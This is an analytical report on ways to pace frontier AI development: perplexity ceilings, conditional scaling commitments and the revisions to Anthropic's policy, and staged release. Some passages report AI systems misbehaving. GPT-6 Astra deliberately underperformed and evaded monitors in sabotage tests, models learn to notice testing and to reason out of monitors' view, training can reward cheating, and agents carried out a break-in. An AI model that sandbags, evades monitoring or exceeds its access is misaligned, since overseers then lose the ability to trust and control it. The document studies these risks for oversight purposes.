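| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | unknown, but "transformative" |

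*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, it would need roughly three to four years. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

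Pachocki considers the matter urgent because of what happened in mathematics. KIberblick reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself from 2027, and that alignment and monitoring would hardly keep up.

He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would set a first limit and a concrete safety milestone, and nobody would go past the limit until the milestone was reached. Then they would set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get worse as perplexity falls, and models to get better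 at noticing when they are being tested.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), when critics raised problems with the measurement, several OpenAI employees replied that this was not yet a specific proposal. As described, the scheme would let companies advance at full speed up to each limit and then stop. Their average speed would depend on how far apart the limits were and how long the milestones took. Lowering the permitted perplexity a little each year instead would be closer to a speed limit.

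A ceiling based on perplexity accounts for some algorithmic progress that a cap on training compute misses. Better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model within the same compute cap, but if they improve pretraining, they also lower the model's perplexity and bring it closer to the ceiling. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

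### How much progress a ceiling would leave

The main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable without improving its base model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of recent progress has come from such sources.

Ivanov took every open-weight reasoning model with a known base model and an ECI score, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the available machine. The remaining 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on text newer than any of the models' training data, and corrected for differences in how models split text into tokens. A linear fit then predicted the finished model's score:

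ECI score = a + b × (base model's log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, so a model should score about seven points higher than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model. Using Epoch AI's method, Ivanov found that the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

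A ceiling that stopped all improvement in perplexity would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress. Over two years, models would gain about 14 points, roughly what they now gain in one. Under a looser ceiling that let perplexity improve at half its usual rate, the fit implies that overall progress would continue at about 76% of its former speed. Ivanov notes that halving the speed is better than nothing and may be the right amount.

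"At most halve" assumes that progress outside pretraining would continue at its old rate. It could speed up, because companies would move chips and researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or it could slow down. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. If that is right, developers may eventually run out of knowledge to draw from a base model that no longer improves. Ivanov's data come from a period when base models were improving, so they don't show which would happen.

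Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for closed models. Some of the 6.9 points may come from distilling stronger closed models, and distillation would add less if a ceiling limited those models too.

The closed companies' record suggests that the share can vary a lot. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from later training. A ceiling just below GPT-4's perplexity would have barely slowed OpenAI during that time.

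Anthropic's figures are similar. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, a ten-point rise that equals about seven months of progress at the ECI's older rate. OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, and GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 although GPT-4.5's base model predicted text better.

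OpenAI's base models have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a ceiling would probably restrict more now than it would have in 2024. Nobody can repeat Ivanov's calculation for the leading closed models until companies measure their base models on a common text.

### Tokens and test texts

The measured value also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 600-character passage, giving each a total loss of 234. One model splits the passage into 130 tokens, for an average loss of 1.8 per token. The other splits it into 180, for an average of 1.3, and so seems to be a much better predictor. Davidmanheim warns that a naive limit would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would appear closer to the ceiling.

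This is easy to correct by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which gives 0.39 for both models. Ivanov made a correction of this kind, but it is less clear that OpenAI did. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures do not account for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The new tokenizer had a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer tokens and a higher loss per token, so the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some real improvement.

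Choosing the test text is a harder problem. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and newer models train on more code than older ones, so some of the recent fall may reflect that shift. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph came from how it was measured, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because perplexities on web text, code and miscellaneous data rose and fell together, and the 52% figure hardly changed with the choice of text, although single datasets agreed less well.

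Since each company tests on its own code, only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable, not the values. A common ceiling would need a shared text that no developer had trained on. An outside tester would have to keep the text secret and replace it as it leaked or aged. In the meantime, each company could agree to limit how fast its own loss falls. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the trend within one family of models matters most at first.

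### Raising the number on purpose

Companies now want a low loss, but a ceiling would give them a reason to raise it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because the model gives Z zero probability and the logarithm of zero is infinite. The model can still be arbitrarily capable.

Much smaller changes would be enough. If a model always reserved a tenth of its probability for a meaningless token, every real token would get 90% of its former probability, and log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model at 0.70 would then measure about 0.81, higher than OpenAI's current models. The company could restore the model's full ability by ignoring the extra token.

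An auditor with access to the model would catch such a crude trick. It would be harder to object if a company left the kind of code the test uses out of pretraining and taught it in a later stage that the test does not cover. According to oaoage, Kaplan also warns that developers can shift the number by how they arrange training or format the test.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a company could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most other plausible measures. Davidmanheim seems right about a company that is acting in good faith and only tempted to cut corners. Catching a company that wants to cheat would require auditors who can inspect its training data and repeat the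 test themselves.

### From prediction to danger

Low perplexity is not dangerous in itself. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity does not show what an agent will do with access to real systems. O'Shei would instead test in isolated environments whether models complete tasks and respect limits on their access. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not show what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

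Pachocki in effect replies that this ignorance is a reason for the limit. A test for a specific danger works only if someone has thought of the danger, and the abilities that appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 may be ones that nobody tests for today. But this argument gives no basis for choosing where to put the ceiling. Text is never perfectly predictable, so loss has an unknown floor above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about a sixth.

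Some evidence links better text prediction to danger more directly. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models built on better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so someone monitoring that reasoning sees less of what the model is working out. A perplexity ceiling could therefore help preserve the main monitoring method until a successor is ready, which fits Pachocki's choice of milestone. The protection would be incomplete because, according to draganover, changes in a model's architecture can further increase its ability to work without visible reasoning.

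*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and developers can shift it. The third drawback, as oaoage summarises it, is that a ceiling would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Rewarding a model for results can also reward it for getting them by cheating. Anthropic would instead track a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan offers to work with OpenAI on shared measures.

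Combining measures would cover more of what perplexity misses, but a ceiling on finished models would still let research continue. Stein-Perlman shares Lifland's worry about the methods that would accumulate in the meantime, and thinks the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole them. He would rather cap research compute or delay the use of new models in research. He also doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that exceeding a limit is safe. If no one does, the first ceiling would either become a long halt or be lifted before the milestone had really been met.

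## Commitments to scale up only if safeguards are ready

Pachocki would let developers pass each perplexity limit only after they reach a safety milestone. Since 2023, AI companies have made similar promises, called conditional scaling commitments, to continue training or releasing stronger models only if stated safeguards are in place. These commitments are tied to particular dangers instead of a single score.

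### How a condition limits speed

A company making this commitment first names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. It then sets tests for the capability and states which safeguards a model that has it would need, such as filters that block dangerous answers and enough security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights. If the tests reveal the capability before the safeguards exist, the company delays the model's release. Under a stricter commitment, it also stops training stronger models.

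The company needs a margin because a model can cross a threshold between tests. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions an early requirement for a sixfold buffer. If effective compute grows about 16-fold a year, a sixfold buffer gives nearly eight months' warning, or about four months if progress is twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not predict capabilities well enough to choose a buffer with confidence.

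Suppose a company at full speed needs six months to reach each new threshold, and the safeguards for the next three thresholds will be ready after 4, 15 and 24 months. The company passes the first threshold in month 6 without stopping. It reaches the second in month 12 and waits until month 15, then reaches the third in month 21 and waits until month 24. Without the commitment, it would have passed the third in month 18. Its average speed is therefore three quarters of full speed, although it is always either advancing at full speed or stopped.

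Now suppose that AI doubles the speed of research, so that each step takes three months. The company still passes the third threshold in month 24, because it spends the time it saves waiting for safeguards. Under a cap on research compute, by contrast, a company would advance faster if its researchers became more productive. But a conditional commitment doesn't slow development when the safeguards are ready early. Waits also create an overhang if researchers keep developing new methods.

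Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between the abilities to develop new capabilities safely, to judge how risky they are, and to restrain development. A conditional commitment makes restraint depend on the judgement of risk. If tests cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold, the company never has to wait for safeguards.

### From one company to twelve

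Anthropic published the first such commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company loosely modelled its "AI safety levels" (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* placed the chatbots of the time at ASL-2. Models at ASL-3 would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or would show some ability to act on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it was too far from existing systems.

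OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

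The frameworks differ in which activities must wait for safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. A "High" threshold therefore does not stop a company from training a stronger model or using one internally.

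### What happened when thresholds came near

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record. The table lists the changes that affect when the company would have to hold a model back.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Training pauses if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Ability to replicate autonomously prompts further checks but no longer triggers stronger safeguards; new threshold for AI research |
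| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI research threshold split into a lower and a higher one; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | General promise to pause removed, along with the lower AI research threshold |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to overall AI progress, not to researchers' productivity |
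| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons redefined |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A steady overall rate of progress does not count as crossing the AI research threshold |

Only one threshold led to a full new set of safeguards. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported activating ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, at reasonable cost. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability despite lacking definitive evidence, and released it with the matching safeguards.

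Neither company had to stop and wait for safeguards to be ready. Anthropic's changelog, which runs to July 2026, lists no model that the company held back for that reason. The commitment probably sped up work on the safeguards, but there is no sign that it delayed the models.

Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers in the same month that it activated ASL-3. It explained that the main danger was many people getting past a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. This reasoning is plausible for biological weapons, but Anthropic still met the standard partly by narrowing it.

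The threshold for AI research matters more for pacing. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned behaviour if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

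The remaining threshold is much higher. A model crosses it if it replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means it grows about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The wording of version 3.0 could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which would have been a much lower threshold by Greenblatt's formula. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading.

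In July, version 3.4 further clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, even if research was then twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company reasons that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration, and concedes that the threshold has proven difficult to define. A month later, it made its disputed statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

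Some revisions tightened the policy, including the thresholds added in 2024 and 2025. But the later changes to the AI research threshold made it harder to cross, and they came as Anthropic's models approached it.

### What became of the promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an implied promise in the first version of Anthropic's policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the promise plainer, describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that wording, which remained in force until February 2026.

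Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to scale up only if safeguards were ready. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but divided everything else into plans it would carry out regardless of what others did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone.

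At the AI research threshold, for example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work, run security research projects and publish reports on its models' risks. It recommends that every developer go much further and make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal a model or use it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also show that even the developer's own chief executive could not get around the rules on the model's use. Anthropic may continue even if it cannot make that argument itself.

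Under the policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

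Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which a rival is a few months behind and has weaker safeguards. Because the leading American companies are so close together, Anthropic would seldom have a clear enough lead for the first promise to apply. The promise to match competitors applies only if all of them have strong safeguards, so one careless rival would cancel it. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but a company can do that without a policy.

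The old promise was also weaker than it looked because it allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but required it to then press the US government to act. Under the current policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards than it did under the second version and tightens them if rivals have strict safeguards or are far behind.

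Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind has described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether it adopts them may depend on what other companies do. When every company's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint, one company abandoning its commitments can lead the others to loosen theirs.

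Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. Still, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its word, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

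### A delay without a threshold

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, which was close to what the promise had described. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

This is the clearest case on record of a frontier company delaying training until its safeguards are ready. But no published threshold triggered the delay. Anthropic set the standard itself, judged that it had fallen short, and will decide when it has met the standard. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Outsiders would find that question easier to answer if Anthropic had published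 the standard in advance.

The episode weakens the claim that competition makes any such delay impossible. Anthropic was able to delay for at least six weeks without proof that its rivals had strong safeguards. That doesn't show it could delay for six months, which is why Amodei now wants a law that applies to every frontier developer.

### Conditions in law

The main duties in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

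The law sets no thresholds and does not give the state power to stop a model, so it limits a company's speed only as far as the company's own framework does. It also gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the promises in its scaling policy do not automatically become enforceable.

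The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to limiting the speed of development. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise to set criteria for acceptable risk, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it meets them. They must also estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, which gives regulators some warning. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic signed in 2025, so it accepted a duty in Europe much like the one it later removed from its own policy. Developers still decide what risk is acceptable and are the first to judge whether a model meets their criteria.

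In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the US government legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI R&D. These thresholds determine who must undergo testing but not when a model must be held back.

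Amodei went further in November. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he wants the government to be able to block a company from training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it publicly. Blocking internal use could slow research too. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

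Amodei's principle for pacing the whole industry would turn a conditional commitment into law. The government would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that reached one without corresponding gains in safety and security. No American rival could then gain an advantage by ignoring the condition, so companies would have less need for clauses about what their competitors do. He would rely on export controls and better security to hold back Chinese developers.

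The principle doesn't yet specify the thresholds or how much safety must improve at each one. If a model becomes twice as good at finding security flaws, it is not obvious what a matching gain in safeguards would be. A regulator could demand a numerical limit on risk or ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a particular model is safe enough to train or use. Lifland thinks either method will inevitably involve contested decisions because the science is so immature. He still supports giving the government the power to block models because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

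Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed.

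### Whether the evidence can carry the decision

The best argument for conditional commitments is that they delay development only when safeguards aren't ready. Companies lose little time if AI turns out to be easy to safeguard, but if a particular danger proves difficult, they wait until it is solved. A fixed compute cap slows development equally in both cases. Conditional commitments also moved into law quickly. Within about two years of Anthropic's first policy, California and the EU were both requiring or encouraging companies to publish frameworks based on the same principle.

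The commitments' flexibility has made them easy to adopt, but it has also let companies revise them. Anthropic chooses its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from public reports. Its policy guarantees an outside review only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the company has cut important information from the public report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request a review at other times. Even a stricter review would often have to rely on unclear evidence.

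Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one, so the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. As AI advances faster, a trial of the same length will lag further behind the latest models.

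A rule could require companies to wait when they are uncertain, so slow testing would delay development. Anthropic did apply ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but it already had them ready, which may be impossible at higher levels. Anthropic cites an assessment by RAND, a research institute, that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A rule that required this level of security would in effect halt development indefinitely, while a rule that didn't could let a company continue with a model that a hostile state might steal.

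In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, which would officially certify those models as safe without slowing development much.

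Westover would object to continuing at full speed until a test fails, even if the test could identify every dangerous deployment. By the time a model failed, a thief could steal the methods for building it, whether or not the company released it. A sudden stop would also leave governments little time to negotiate, and other countries have less reason to trust a promise to stop later than a slowdown that has already begun. Companies might even withhold models from customers and avoid risky tests so that they don't produce evidence that would require them to stop.

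Some of this criticism applies less to Amodei's proposal, which could block training as well as deployment and counts security among the safeguards. Setting thresholds well below the dangerous level would also make companies stop earlier. But they would have to do so on weaker evidence, and weak evidence made the existing thresholds so easy to dispute.

Westover would start by slowing research directly, for instance by barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI R&D, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk. A conditional rule could run alongside this limit. The company in the worked example would then approach each threshold more slowly and spend less time waiting there, and the limit would still apply if the tests missed a threshold.

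## Staged release and limits on deployment

A company whose safeguards are not quite ready can release a model to a few trusted users first and add others as it learns how the model behaves. Developers call this staged release, and it is an alternative to withholding the model or giving it to everyone at once.

### Stages and throttles

A complete staged release has six steps, though few models go through all of them.

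| Stage | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Anthropic's "Model 2", August 2026 |
| Selected partners | A few named organisations | Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 |
| Vetted users | People in approved work, such as cyberdefence | GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026 |
| Paying customers | Subscribers and businesses | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
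| Everyone | The general public | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | GPT-2, November 2019 |

At every stage before the last, the developer can also restrict how people use the model. A cap on the number of users keeps the group small enough to monitor. A cap on the rate of use, such as hourly requests per account, limits the damage one user can do before anyone notices. The developer can also block some tasks, such as attacking a computer network, and limit the model's autonomy, for example by making it ask a person before each major step or by cutting off its internet access.

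Blocking tasks requires software that recognises a forbidden request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse forbidden requests. Misuse classifiers, programs that look for signs of forbidden activity, check each answer as the model writes it. If a classifier flags an answer, the system can pause while a larger model reads the conversation. OpenAI also reviews accounts for patterns that appear only across several conversations.

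A developer needs a rule for moving between stages, preferably written before each stage begins, because customers will be waiting by the time it ends. The rule should set how much trouble-free use is enough to move to the next stage and which failures would return the model to an earlier one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI announced a timetable ("in the coming weeks") but no such rule.

A developer can easily withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, the company had switched both off for every customer by the next day. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so releasing the weights, the last step, needs much stronger evidence than the earlier steps.

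### What a clean stage can detect

Suppose that 50 partners make 200 requests each, and none of the 10,000 uses causes harm. If every use has the same independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A stage with 10,000 uses and no harmful events rules out only harmful-event rates above 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. One harmful event would raise that bound to about 1 in 2,100.

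The next stage is usually much larger. If it brings 100,000 uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30 harmful events. Whatever the size of the first stage, if the next is ten times as large, a clean record is compatible with about 30 expected events. To be confident of fewer than one expected event, the developer would need a trial three times as large as the stage that follows it, which defeats the purpose of starting small.

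Small stages are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, 10,000 legitimate requests will produce about 100 examples. OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 preview to look for this kind of fault, testing whether legitimate users could still do their work.

This method cannot rule out rare harms. Ruling out a harm rate above one in a million takes three million uses without an incident, and even one in a million would be far too high for help with a biological weapon.

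Deliberate harm also violates the formula's assumptions. Companies choose partners who are unlikely to attack anyone, so a clean record among partners is weak evidence of what criminals would do. Once one attacker finds a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the safeguards, thousands of others can copy it. Honest users' requests aren't independent either, because people in one organisation tend to ask for similar things. About 20 partners took part in the GPT-5.6 preview. If each partner's requests were similar enough to count as one observation, a clean preview would rule out only rates above about 14%, however many requests the partners made.

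The model may behave well only while someone is watching. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to. Under similar instructions, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. Undetected harm looks the same as harmless use, so if monitors catch only half of harmful events, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

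Some harm also appears too late for developers to notice it during a preview. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until a week afterwards. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, but a hacker could use a preview to find a flaw in a bank's software and wait six months to exploit it.

Developers partly make up for these weaknesses by searching for failures instead of waiting for them. Before the preview, OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work in many contexts, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, for 80 years. For Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found about half as many serious warning signs as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful, but even finding no serious warning signs would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 18,000.

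### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a weaker version, fearing that larger ones would make misinformation much easier to produce. In May it began releasing larger versions one at a time, and it published the full model in November. Each release put weights online for anyone to download, so OpenAI could not have reversed it. The Decoder notes that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether staging prevents harm, but it illustrates how competitors can make a delay pointless.

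Restricted release returned in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for any existing safeguards. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software. This let them look for flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

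The restriction on the general public lasted less than three months. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Existing partners got Mythos 5, for which Anthropic planned to lift some of the safeguards.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company cut off all customers to make sure it complied. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to Newsday, Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only to government-approved American organisations. Its successor, Anthropic's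 *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is open to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

OpenAI moved faster from one stage to the next. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. It slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, and meanwhile gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Many defenders had found that frontier models refused too many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

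OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that even this short wait frustrated users and that Altman apologised.

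Anthropic's latest restriction has no fixed end. In November, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of the standard that more capable models need (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause pushed back some launches and is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining. It works as a conditional commitment, but Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough.

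### Government testing before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of powerful models before release. Developers may have to allow for a government access period of up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), and the government would run classified benchmarks. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance.

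The government soon did something close to that. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to the 20 or so partners while CAISI evaluated the model. OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials and sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it. OpenAI had said at the start of the preview that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyberdefenders.

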